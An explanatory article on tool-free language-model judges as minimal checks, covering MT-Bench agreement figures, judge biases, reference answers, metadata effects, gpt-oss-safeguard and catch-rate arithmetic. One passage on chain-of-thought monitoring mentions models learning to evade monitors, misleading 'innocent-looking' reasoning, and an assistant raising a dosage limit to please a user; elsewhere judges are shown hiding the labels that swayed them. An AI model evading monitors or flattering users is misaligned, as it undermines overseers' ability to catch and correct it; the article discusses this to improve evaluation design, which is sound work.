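# Tool-free language-model judges as a minimal check on other models

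## What a tool-free judge is

A tool-free judge is a language model that assesses another model's output using only the text in its prompt and what it learned in training. It cannot search the web, run code, open files or ask anyone a question. Its appeal is that it is cheap, since a judgment takes one model call, with perhaps a page of text as input and a score or label as output. As a minimal check, it is a first test that should catch some faulty outputs, but its approval does not certify that an output is sound.

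A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. The prompt is the text the program receives, and the reply is the continuation it produces. Assistants such as ChatGPT are language models further trained to follow instructions. The same kind of program can act as a judge, because a grade is a fitting continuation of a prompt that contains a question, an answer and a request to grade the answer from 1 to 10.

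You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as a function. In slightly simpler notation:

*y* = *J*(*x*, *C*)

Here *x* is the output under assessment, *C* is the context supplied with it, and *y* is the verdict, which may be a score, a preference or a written critique. The context can include the user's original question, a list of criteria (a rubric), an answer known to be good (a reference answer), or examples of earlier gradings. Together *x* and *C* are all the evidence the judge has about the case, so it cannot tell apart two situations that differ only in something missing from both. The word "function" is a little loose, since language models usually pick their words partly at random and the same *x* and *C* can produce a different verdict on a second run.

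Suppose a user asks an assistant how much paracetamol an adult may take, and the assistant replies that the limit is ten 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. The leaflet for *Boots Paracetamol 500mg Tablets (16 Caplets)* on emc, a British online collection of medicine leaflets, sets the adult limit at eight. The NHS, the British health service, gives the same maximum in *How and when to take paracetamol for adults*, and adds that one or two extra tablets are unlikely to do harm, although too much paracetamol can damage the liver. The assistant's answer therefore contradicts the leaflet, though it would not necessarily injure someone who followed it. The error is easy to miss because the sentence is fluent and plausible and only one number in it is wrong.

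The assistant's sentence is *x*. If *C* contains only the user's question and an instruction to mark the answer correct or incorrect, the judge has to recall the limit from training. If *C* also contains the dosage paragraph of the leaflet, the judge has to compare eight with ten. The judge uses no tools in either case, but the second task is much easier because the person who assembled *C* included that paragraph.

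Both versions are pointwise judging, in which the judge assesses one answer alone. In pairwise judging, *x* consists of two answers, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. This difference matters for checking because the better answer can still be wrong. If a second assistant had said twelve tablets, a pairwise judge could correctly prefer the answer of ten, even though ten also contradicts the leaflet.

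### How it differs from other ways of evaluating text

Human raters were the original standard, and researchers still use them to validate judges, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Before language-model judges, researchers used automatic metrics to reduce the cost. BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. If the reference is "An adult may take up to eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours," the same sentence with "ten" in place of "eight" shares 13 of its 14 words and would score very well despite giving the wrong limit. "No more than 4 grams a day" gives the correct limit but shares no words with the reference. A judge that works from meaning can in principle get both cases right.

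A reward model is more closely related to a tool-free judge. Developers train it, typically on records of human preferences, to output a single number that guides the training of another model. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), a reward model scores each response independently, and the higher score marks the preferred response. Its standard of quality is stored in its parameters, so a developer who wants a different standard has to retrain it, whereas the user of a prompted judge rewrites the instructions. The line between reward models and judges is blurry. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several models that researchers trained specifically to judge, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, and Prometheus uses an explicit rubric. Some recent reward models also write out their reasoning before they score. All of these can be tool-free judges under the formula.

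An agentic judge gathers evidence or carries out checks before it decides. For the paracetamol answer, it might look up the current leaflet. You et al. classify judges by their procedure. To count as agentic, a judge must have at least one step that obtains evidence, tests a particular claim, or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check, and it must use the result in what follows. A long chain of reasoning within one reply does not qualify, nor does a vote among judges that each give an overall score independently.

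That line does not exactly match the one between judges with tools and judges without them. A debate in which judges read each other's arguments and revise their views counts as agentic even if none of them can search. A system that always fetches the leaflet before asking for a verdict also counts as agentic, although the model that gives the verdict still sees a fixed packet. It seems most useful to call that model a tool-free judge and to treat the fetching as part of its surroundings.

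### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published the first systematic study of the practice in 2023. Their paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared the verdicts of large language models (LLMs) with those of people. They had already tried the idea in a blog post that March, and other groups were trying it too. They argued that standard tests missed what users cared about. For example, fine-tuning the small model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 35.2 to 37.3, but raised its score on a ten-point scale judged by GPT-4 from 2.74 to 5.95. They interpreted this as the model quickly learning a style that GPT-4 and, roughly speaking, people prefer.

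The researchers built two sources of human votes. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories such as writing, reasoning and mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, earning about a dollar per question. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models, vote for the better reply and only then learn which models they were. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month, and the study sampled 3,000 of them.

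GPT-4, from OpenAI, was the strongest of the judges. On the first turn of MT-Bench its pairwise verdicts compared with human votes as follows.

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a human agree | Two humans agree | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The results for the follow-up questions were nearly the same. In the Arena sample, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd on 64% of votes when ties were included and 87% when they were excluded.

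These figures made the method respectable, but the row without ties leaves out the cases where GPT-4 was unstable. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie when GPT-4 contradicted itself. That row rests on 859 votes, against 1,343 in the row above. The figures also don't show that GPT-4 judges better than a person, even though it agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. As Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix, if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A fairer ceiling is how often an individual agrees with the human majority, which was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 comes close to the 90% but falls well short of the 81%.

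Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% when one was plainly better. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The voters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This may reflect good judgment by GPT-4 or merely persuasive writing, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The votes measured preference, and the researchers acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into this one measure and largely neglected safety.

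The study also tested pointwise judging, which it calls single answer grading. This scales better because ten models produce only ten answers to score per question, but 45 pairs to compare. According to the study, pointwise judging may miss small differences between answers, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. GPT-4's separate scores, converted into preferences, matched its own pairwise verdicts 97% of the time when ties were excluded. They matched human votes as often as the pairwise verdicts did when ties were excluded (85%), but less often when ties were included (60% against 66%).

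Mathematics gave worse results. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. One question was about the total price of ten books. GPT-4 gave the right total, $280, when asked directly, but when it judged two wrong answers it endorsed one of them, $295, and copied the error into its own working. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6 of 20. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then adding that solution to the prompt as a reference answer, cut them to 3. The same model thus did far better with a different *C*, though the sample was very small.

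Zheng and colleagues also named three biases that later work has pursued at length:

- Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept to its verdict in 65% of cases, and the other two judges did so in fewer than half.
- Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a preference for longer answers that their quality does not explain. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each fell for needless padding in 91.3% of 23 test answers, GPT-4 in 8.7%.
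- Self-enhancement bias, or self-preference, is a judge's preference for its own writing. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 favoured themselves by 10% and 25% relative to human votes, GPT-3.5 did not, and the authors considered their data too thin to settle whether the effect was real.

### Where such judges work now

Grading benchmarks remains the most visible use. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a typical design by other researchers, who picked 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 compare each model's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4. The results tracked the Arena's human votes better than other common automated benchmarks did.

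Developers also use judges' verdicts in training. According to You and colleagues, judges now supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a high score, and they filter the synthetic text used to train new models. Errors in rewards can do more harm than errors in a benchmark, which put a model in the wrong place in a ranking. If a judge consistently scores one kind of bad answer too highly, the model learns to give more answers of that kind.

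The third use is screening, in which a judge checks an output before anyone receives it. Moderation models such as Llama Guard sort prompts and replies into categories of unsafe content. In a randomized trial of AI-written summaries for neurosurgical outpatients, four judges from a different model family than the summarizing model scored each summary from 0 to 10. The protocol called for a new summary whenever the score fell below 7, and physicians still reviewed what the patients received. The paracetamol example is also a case of screening, the use in which the purpose of a minimal check is clearest.

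### Two senses of "low capability"

A judge of this kind can be "low-capability" in two ways. It may have few powers, with no tools and only a small packet of text to read. Or the model may be weak, in that it knows less, reasons less reliably or follows instructions badly. Neither implies the other. GPT-4 in the 2023 study was a strong model for its time but had no tools. TIR-Judge-8B, one of the agentic judges that You and colleagues compare, is a small model, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size), but it can run code. The same comparison includes RRM-7B, which is about as small and works without tools.

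A very strong judge checking the paracetamol answer without the leaflet may apply an outdated limit if the manufacturer has changed it since the model's training. A weak judge may have the leaflet and still pick the wrong limit, because the dosage section gives four, from two tablets for the youngest children to eight for adults. Search would help the first judge, but the second needs to get better at reading the evidence it already has.

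Zheng and colleagues provide direct evidence that a judge can fail solely because its model is weak. They tried Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot of their own, as a cheaper substitute for GPT-4. Without special training, it gave the same verdict when the answers were swapped in at most 16.2% of cases. Depending on the prompt, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its replies ignored the required format, making them hard for a program to read. They then trained it, still without tools, on 20,000 Arena votes and had it choose among three labels instead of writing out a verdict. The format errors disappeared and consistency rose to 65%. Excluding ties, its agreement with human votes reached 85.5%, close to GPT-4's 87%, though the gap was wider with ties included.

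Confusing the two senses leads to bad inferences. Poor results from a small judge do not show that a strong one needs tools, nor do good results from GPT-4 without tools show that a small model could do the same work. Whether a judge is weak also depends on the model it assesses. A judge that can reliably check a small chatbot's arithmetic may be of little use on a proof from a much stronger system.

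## What the judge is shown and what it returns

A tool-free judge's accuracy depends largely on which texts people put in its prompt and what form they choose for the verdict. Designers of a minimal check usually prefer a narrow input, such as one question and one answer, because it takes little compute and lets readers quickly see what the verdict is based on. Adding another text lets the judge catch a further kind of fault, but it also gives the judge something new to get wrong.

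### The answer, the question and the source

Suppose the judge sees only the assistant's claim that the limit is ten 500 mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours. It can check whether the claim is clear, whether it contradicts itself and whether it fits what the judge model learned in training. If the assistant had written "ten 500 mg tablets, or 4 grams", the judge could find the error by multiplying, because ten tablets contain 5 grams. The actual claim has no internal error, so the verdict depends on what the model learned about the limit, and nothing in the verdict shows whether it learned the correct one.

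Adding the user's question lets the judge detect when the assistant has answered a different one. "Eight tablets" is correct for an adult but dangerous for a small child, and a judge without the question cannot tell which of them the advice was for. The question also exposes the judge to the user's assumptions. If the user wrote "I know the limit is ten, but can I take them all before lunch?", the judge may accept that limit and assess only the advice about timing.

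The judge and the checked model should also work from the same task. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes tasks whose instructions omit a file path that the grader later assumes. A model that fails such a task may have just guessed a different path. A judge makes a smaller version of the same error when it marks an answer down for omitting a warning that nobody asked the assistant to include.

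With the leaflet added, the judge no longer has to rely on memory. This is the largest improvement available in the example, but it creates three new ways to fail. The judge can pick the limit for the wrong age group. The leaflet can be out of date or belong to a different product, in which case even a careful judge will apply the wrong limit. The leaflet can also omit a point that the assistant got right.

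The instructions determine how the judge treats claims that the source doesn't cover. One judge prompt in *JudgeBench* includes a groundedness criterion, under which a response may contain only information from the supplied context. Suppose the packet holds only the dosage paragraph and the assistant correctly adds, as the NHS does, that one or two extra tablets are unlikely to do harm. A judge that applies the criterion strictly must mark the answer down for this true statement. A hospital may want that for an assistant that reads leaflets. In a general fact check it produces false alarms, so the prompt needs to separate claims that the source contradicts from claims that it doesn't cover.

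### Reference answers

A reference answer helps the judge more than a source document does, because someone has already found the relevant fact and stated it. A judge with "An adult may take up to eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours" in its packet cannot pick the wrong age group. But someone has to write a reference for every question, whereas the same leaflet can be used for every question about that medicine. Writing references is practical for benchmarks, which ask the same questions many times, but rarely for checks on live conversations.

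In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) examined how well a judge grades when it has no reference answer and does not know the answer itself. They collected 1,200 model responses that people had labelled for correctness. The questions came from existing datasets and from a difficult new set on business and finance, which includes comparing the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership interests between companies. They found that a model's ability to grade other models' responses to a question was strongly connected to its ability to answer that question. Judges could agree well with the human labels overall and still struggle on the questions they had failed to answer themselves.

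Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 questions and correctly grades 95% of the responses to those, but only 60% of the responses to the other 20. Its overall accuracy is 88%, but it does little better than a coin toss on the hard questions, where a user most needs the check.

Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person. They also varied the quality of the references, and found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with the human annotators when it had high-quality references than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did with references written by a model. This suggests that money spent on good references can replace some of the money spent on a better judge. It is also a reason for caution about the gains that Zheng and colleagues saw when GPT-4 graded mathematics with its own solutions as references.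 That method works only where the judge can solve the problem, because otherwise the packet presents a wrong answer as the correct one.

A judge that trusts a wrong reference will reject correct answers and accept answers that repeat the mistake. More often, the reference is correct but incomplete. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of language models that analyse legal documents, used a judge to score answers to 20 questions with verified references. The judge must treat the reference as the authoritative truth and check names, dates, amounts and percentages against it. Its prompt also includes a warning that the reference may be terse, so that the judge does not penalise harmless extra detail.

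The same prompt has rules for answers of "not found". The judge should prefer a partial answer to "not found" if the reference confirms that the documents contain the fact, and should prefer "not found" if the reference confirms that the fact is absent. Without such rules, a judge might prefer whichever answer looks more helpful, even one that invents a contract clause.

Reference answers suit questions with a limited range of correct answers. For a poem, or for advice on how to word a difficult letter, a reference is only one of many good responses, and a judge that measures closeness to it will penalise originality.

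### Rubrics

For such tasks, designers more often write a rubric. It lets the judge notice omissions, which are hard to see in a fluent answer. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, grades answers to one group of tasks on the conclusion, the facts of the case, the reasoning and the statutes. Without that rubric, a judge might approve a persuasive opinion that cites no law.

The number of criteria also matters. A pairwise prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors in a single overall verdict. A judge given that prompt could mark the ten-tablet answer down for accuracy but make up the difference for a detailed and helpful account of how to space the doses. For a check on dosage, it seems safer to ask about the dose alone, though the judge may then approve an answer with the right number of tablets and a dangerous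 error elsewhere.

A judge may apply a written rule inconsistently. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) used a judge to find communication and collaboration skills in job advertisements for machine-learning engineers. Under one rule in the prompt, a single mention of mentoring or guiding counted as evidence of communication skill only if the advertisement elaborated on it or gave other signs. Even after the researchers carefully refined the prompt, the judge occasionally applied such fine-grained rules inconsistently. It did not invent evidence when it did this, so a check for fabricated evidence would not have caught the problem. The researchers recommend that people review borderline and internally inconsistent cases.

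Researchers can choose a judge by how well it applies a particular rubric. For *PLawBench*, three legal experts graded each response in a sample of at least 10% of the questions from each legal domain, and the researchers compared the experts' scores with those of three candidate judges. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview's scores were closest to the experts', so they chose it. This procedure is sensible, but it does not guarantee that the best candidate is good enough.

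### The checked model's reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A judge that sees this passage can sometimes detect a fault that isn't visible in the answer. The reasoning might show that the assistant mistook the tablets for a weaker product, or that it read the correct limit and then raised it to please the user. People who monitor AI systems for misconduct are very interested in the second case. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing both its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

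The new error is that the judge may trust reasoning that is incomplete or misleading. A tidy derivation can make a wrong answer look checked. Brodsky (2026) notes in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, a report on new research, that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In testing models before their release, the AI Security Institute found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A judge should therefore treat the reasoning as possible evidence of wrongdoing but give it much less weight as evidence of innocence.

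Training raises a separate problem, because the judge's verdict then changes the model that produced the reasoning. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines advised developers to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning, so that models do not learn to evade chain-of-thought monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Graders could see the chain of thought during some of the training of earlier OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

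The answer being judged can sway the judge as well as inform it, and no choice of inputs removes this related problem.

### Metadata

Metadata is information about an answer that is not part of its text, such as its date or its author's education. It can be evidence of quality, as when a date lets a judge notice that an answer about dosage is older than the current leaflet. But a judge may also give weight to metadata that has no bearing on quality, and may not say so in its explanation.

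Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with invented metadata. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of texts from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Each prompt contained a pair, followed by a sentence about each text, for example that the first dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. The judge had to choose the better text and briefly explain why. The researchers then swapped the two sentences, changed nothing else and asked again. They used settings that suppress random variation, so a change of verdict should come from the swap.

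The table gives their results for creative writing. "Shift" is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the judge chose the first text when it carried the favoured label and when the other text did. "Mentions" is the share of explanations that referred to the label.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Mentions | Shift towards "educated" | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
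| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's preference for stories dated 2025 was very strong, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. Labels for the author's age and for human or machine authorship also affected verdicts. Gender labels had little effect, with shifts from −6 to +4 points in no consistent direction.

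On the factual questions the shifts were somewhat smaller on average (18 points against 23), and the judges mentioned the labels more often (10% of explanations against 2%). Gemma and Qwen referred to the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations but still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Qwen also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, although swapping that label moved its choices by only 3 points. Someone who relied on the explanations to find out which labels mattered would therefore have missed most of the effects and overestimated the effect of ethnicity on Qwen's choices.

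There are reasons for caution about the size of these effects. A date of 1950 is a fair reason to distrust a scientific explanation but a poor reason to dislike a story, and the largest date effect in the table comes from stories. The six judges are older models. The prompt also listed the choice before the explanation, so a judge that followed it picked a winner before explaining why. A judge that reasoned first might mention the labels more often, but the experiment did not test this. On the other hand, the shifts are net figures. If a swap moved 20 verdicts towards the newer text and 10 towards the older one, the table would show a shift of 10, even though 30 verdicts had changed.

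The simplest precaution is to leave out any metadata that the judge does not need. The prompt in *TrustJudge* includes an instruction not to favour certain assistant names. Removing the names seems more dependable, since the judge then has no names to disregard. Where a date or a source has to stay, designers can repeat the swap test on their own packets, which takes one more call per case.

### Labels, scores and preferences

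The simplest output is a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". A program can act on it immediately, and people can compare it with their own labels. But it doesn't show how wrong an answer is, since a limit of ten tablets and a limit of a hundred are both labelled "incorrect". Some designs add a middle category. *SECQUE* (2025), a benchmark of financial analysis, scores answers 0 for incorrect, 1 for partially correct and 2 for correct. To even out variation between runs, it calls the judge five times with the same prompt, combines the five scores and uses two thresholds to convert the result back into 0, 1 or 2.

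A longer scale, say 1 to 10, can express finer differences and lets the user choose how strict to be. But it combines severity and confidence in one number, so a 6 may reflect a small fault or an uncertain judgment that there is a large one. Someone also has to pick a threshold for acting on the score, and a threshold that suits one judge model may be too strict or too lenient for another.

G-Eval, a scoring method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, extracts more information from the same judgment. When a language model is about to write a score, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. Ordinary scoring keeps one number and discards the rest. G-Eval multiplies each possible score *s* by its probability *p*(*s*) and adds up the results:

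score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

Suppose a judge scoring an answer puts a probability of 0.2 on a score of 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.3 on 5. The weighted score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. If another answer gets 0.3 on 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.2 on 5, its weighted score is 3.9. The most likely score for both answers is 4, so their plain scores would usually tie, while their weighted scores differ slightly.

This is a clear gain for ranking many answers, but the average can mislead when the goal is to catch bad ones. A judge that gives a probability of 0.775 to a score of 5 and 0.225 to a score of 1, the worst possible grade, also averages 4.1. A safety check might do better to set a limit on the probability of a very low score. Either approach requires access to the probabilities, or enough repeated calls to estimate them. These probabilities describe what the judge is likely to write, which may differ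 from how likely it is to be right.

Explanations fit this kind of output badly. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) presents a method for matching a judge's distribution of verdicts to that of humans, but acknowledges that each explanation corresponds to a single sampled verdict. In the last example, the judge would usually write a paragraph defending a 5, and the reader would not see the case for a 1.

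Asking the judge which of two answers it prefers avoids having to set a scale, and a preference is often easier to give. However, a wrong answer can still win, even when ties are allowed. The judge in *Inject or Navigate?* declares a tie if both answers are equally correct or equally wrong, so a tie can mean two sound answers or two that nobody should see. Preferences are suitable for choosing between two models or two drafts. To decide whether an answer can be released, the judge needs a fixed standard, such as a label defined by a leaflet or a rubric.

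Most designs also ask for a short explanation, whatever form the verdict takes. The explanation is most useful when it points to something a person can verify quickly. "The leaflet gives eight tablets for adults" is more useful than "The answer is clear and authoritative" because a person can confirm it in a few seconds, whether or not it describes how the judge reached its verdict. If the explanation comes before the verdict, as in the *TrustJudge* prompt, it can also influence the verdict, because a language model chooses each word based on the words before it.

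### The "unknown" option

A judge that can return only "correct" or "incorrect" has to guess when its packet does not settle the matter. Suppose a user asks whether paracetamol is safe alongside another medicine, and the judge's packet contains only the dosage paragraph. The judge cannot tell from that paragraph whether an answer is correct. If it can return "unknown", the system can then pass the case to a person or to a judge with search.

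"Unknown" means that evidence is missing, which neither a tie nor a middle score shows. A tie means that two answers seem equally good, and a score of 5 out of 10 often means a mediocre answer. The instructions should therefore define "unknown" by the evidence, for example by asking for it when the leaflet neither supports nor contradicts the claim. If they only invite the judge to express doubt, each judge has to set its own standard.

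A person has to check each answer the judge marks "unknown", so a judge that always returns "unknown" makes no mistakes but saves no work. If a judge returns it for 200 of 1,000 answers and a person needs three minutes for each, the review takes ten hours. Designers should report how often the judge declines as well as how accurate it is when it decides, since a judge can improve its accuracy by declining more cases. They also need some evidence that it declines the right ones. The option helps with gaps in knowledge that the judge can detect, but it does little about confident errors, such as those made by a judge that has learned the wrong dosage limit.

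### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes, is a narrow-input judge for content moderation that outside developers can download. The developer supplies one text and a written policy, which serves as the rubric, and the model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a label. In the version that mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes, the policy goes in as the main instruction and the reply ends with either VIOLATION or SAFE.

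OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with the general-purpose models they were built from, the larger GPT-5, and Safety Reasoner, a similar judge that OpenAI uses internally. The first column of results comes from an internal test in which the judge received several policies at once. The other two columns give F1 scores on public sets of texts. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flagged texts that break the policy.

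| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% accuracy comes from a strict test, which counted the judge as correct on a text only if it matched the expected label under every policy in the prompt. A judge that was right 90% of the time on each policy, with independent errors, would get seven policies right together only about 48% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy for one policy and one text, which is the figure a developer with a narrow check would want. The comparison between models is more informative.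 Training for the task raised the larger model's accuracy from 32.5% to 46.3%, slightly above GPT-5's, although the gain on the public sets was under three points.

The same report shows how unreliable such a judge can be when it answers from memory. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b without web access answered 14.2% correctly and 82.2% incorrectly, and gave no answer to less than 4%. OpenAI was testing the model as a chatbot, a use it does not recommend, and SimpleQA's questions may be harder than one about a common painkiller. Even so, a developer who wanted this model to check the paracetamol answer would be wise to write the limits into the policy rather than count on the model to decline when it does not know.

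Its explanations need the same caution as those of other judges. OpenAI did not train the models' reasoning directly and warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret. A moderator who reads the reasoning to learn why a text received its label should compare that reasoning with the policy.

OpenAI acknowledges that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when developers lack enough examples to train a classifier, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when speed matters less than a well-explained label. Reasoning through a policy is slow and expensive for a large platform. For its own Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers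 to select texts for closer review. In some cases it also runs the judge in the background after the user has received the reply, and can intervene later.

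## How much a verdict is worth

The percentage of cases in which a judge agrees with humans, which people often use to sum up its reliability, is a poor guide to its value as a minimal check. Suppose human reviewers label 1,000 outputs and find 100 of them bad. A judge that agrees with them 80% of the time makes 200 mistakes. It would be useless if it missed all 100 bad outputs and rejected 100 good ones, but a decent first filter if it caught all 100 bad outputs and rejected 200 good ones.

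Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human votes 85% of the time. That figure also doesn't measure how often GPT-4 can tell whether an answer is correct, because the voters chose between two answers, and a wrong answer can win such a vote.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

Three numbers describe a check. The catch rate *c* is the share of bad outputs that the judge rejects, the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of good outputs that it rejects, and the base rate *b* is the share of all outputs that are bad. The base rate depends on the checked model and its users, so the same judge can be worth more in one setting than in another.

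Take 1,000 outputs with a base rate of 10%, and a judge with *c* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.04.

| | Judge rejects | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 36 | 864 | 900 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Before the check, 10% of the outputs were bad. Of the 939 that passed, 75 (8%) were bad, so an output approved by this judge is only slightly safer than an unchecked one. A rejection is more informative, since 25 of the 61 rejected outputs (41%) were bad.

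The same calculation works for any base rate *b* when done in odds. The odds that an output is bad start at *b*/(1 − *b*), here 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*), which is 0.78 for this judge, and a rejection multiplies them by *c*/*f*, which is 6.25. Because *f* is small, the value of a pass depends almost entirely on the catch rate *c*. To reduce the share of bad outputs from 10% to 1% among those that pass, a judge with the same false-alarm rate would have to catch about 91% of bad outputs.

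The judge is still a reasonable way to choose which outputs a person should read, though its approval is very weak evidence that an output is good. A reviewer with time to read 61 outputs would find about six bad ones in a random sample, but 25 among those the judge rejected. Reading the rejected outputs is less productive when bad ones are rare. If only 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, the judge rejects 25 of them and 396 good ones, so the reviewer reads about 16 false alarms for each bad output.

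### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

In the example, the judge agrees with the human labels on 25 + 864 = 889 outputs, or 88.9%. A program that passed every output without reading it would agree on 90%, since high agreement is easy to reach when most outputs are good.

Cohen's kappa is a common remedy. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their usual share of rejections:

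κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chrome for Developers' guide *Build an expert judge* illustrates chance agreement with two experts who flip coins to label a dataset of half passes and half fails, and who agree 50% of the time. Chance agreement is much higher when bad outputs are rare. In the example, the reviewers reject 10% and the judge rejects 6.1%, so chance agreement is *p*ₑ = 0.1 × 0.061 + 0.9 × 0.939 = 0.851. Observed agreement is 0.889, so kappa is (0.889 − 0.851)/(1 − 0.851), or about 0.25.

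The next table compares this judge with the program that passes everything and with a much stronger judge, all at a base rate of 10%.

| Judge | *c* | *f* | Agreement | Kappa | Bad outputs among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 0% | 90.0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Judge in the example | 25% | 4% | 88.9% | 0.25 | 8.0% |
| Stronger judge | 90% | 10% | 90.0% | 0.59 | 1.2% |

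Agreement does not separate the useless program from the strong judge, but kappa clearly does. However, kappa combines missed faults and false alarms into one number, and it changes with the base rate. With no change in its behaviour, the strong judge would have a kappa of 0.80 if half the outputs were bad and 0.14 if only 1% were. It seems best to report *c* and *f*, with kappa as a supplement.

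Researchers still often validate a judge by raw agreement on a small sample. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a judge to decide whether reported software flaws matched known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 of the findings without seeing the judge's decisions, and the judge agreed with them on 48. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99%. Both disagreements were real matches that the judge had rejected. The judge therefore missed a fifth of the real matches if the sample contained ten, but only a twentieth if it contained forty. The researchers then ran a more informative check, reviewing every finding the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation, and found only one false acceptance.

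### Estimating the share of bad outputs

Someone who runs a benchmark usually wants to know how often a model fails, and cares less about which particular outputs are bad. The judge in the example rejects 6.1% of the outputs, although 10% are bad. If *c* and *f* are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. The judge's rejection rate *r* combines the bad outputs it catches and the good ones it rejects by mistake:

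*r* = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*)

With *r* = 0.061, this is (0.061 − 0.04)/(0.25 − 0.04) = 0.021/0.21 = 0.10, the correct 10%.

Without the correction, the judge's rejection rate understates differences between models. If a developer cut the share of bad outputs from 10% to 1%, the rejection rate would fall only from 6.1% to 4.2%. This judge's rejection rate also underestimates the share of bad outputs when that share is above about 5% and overestimates it when the share is lower.

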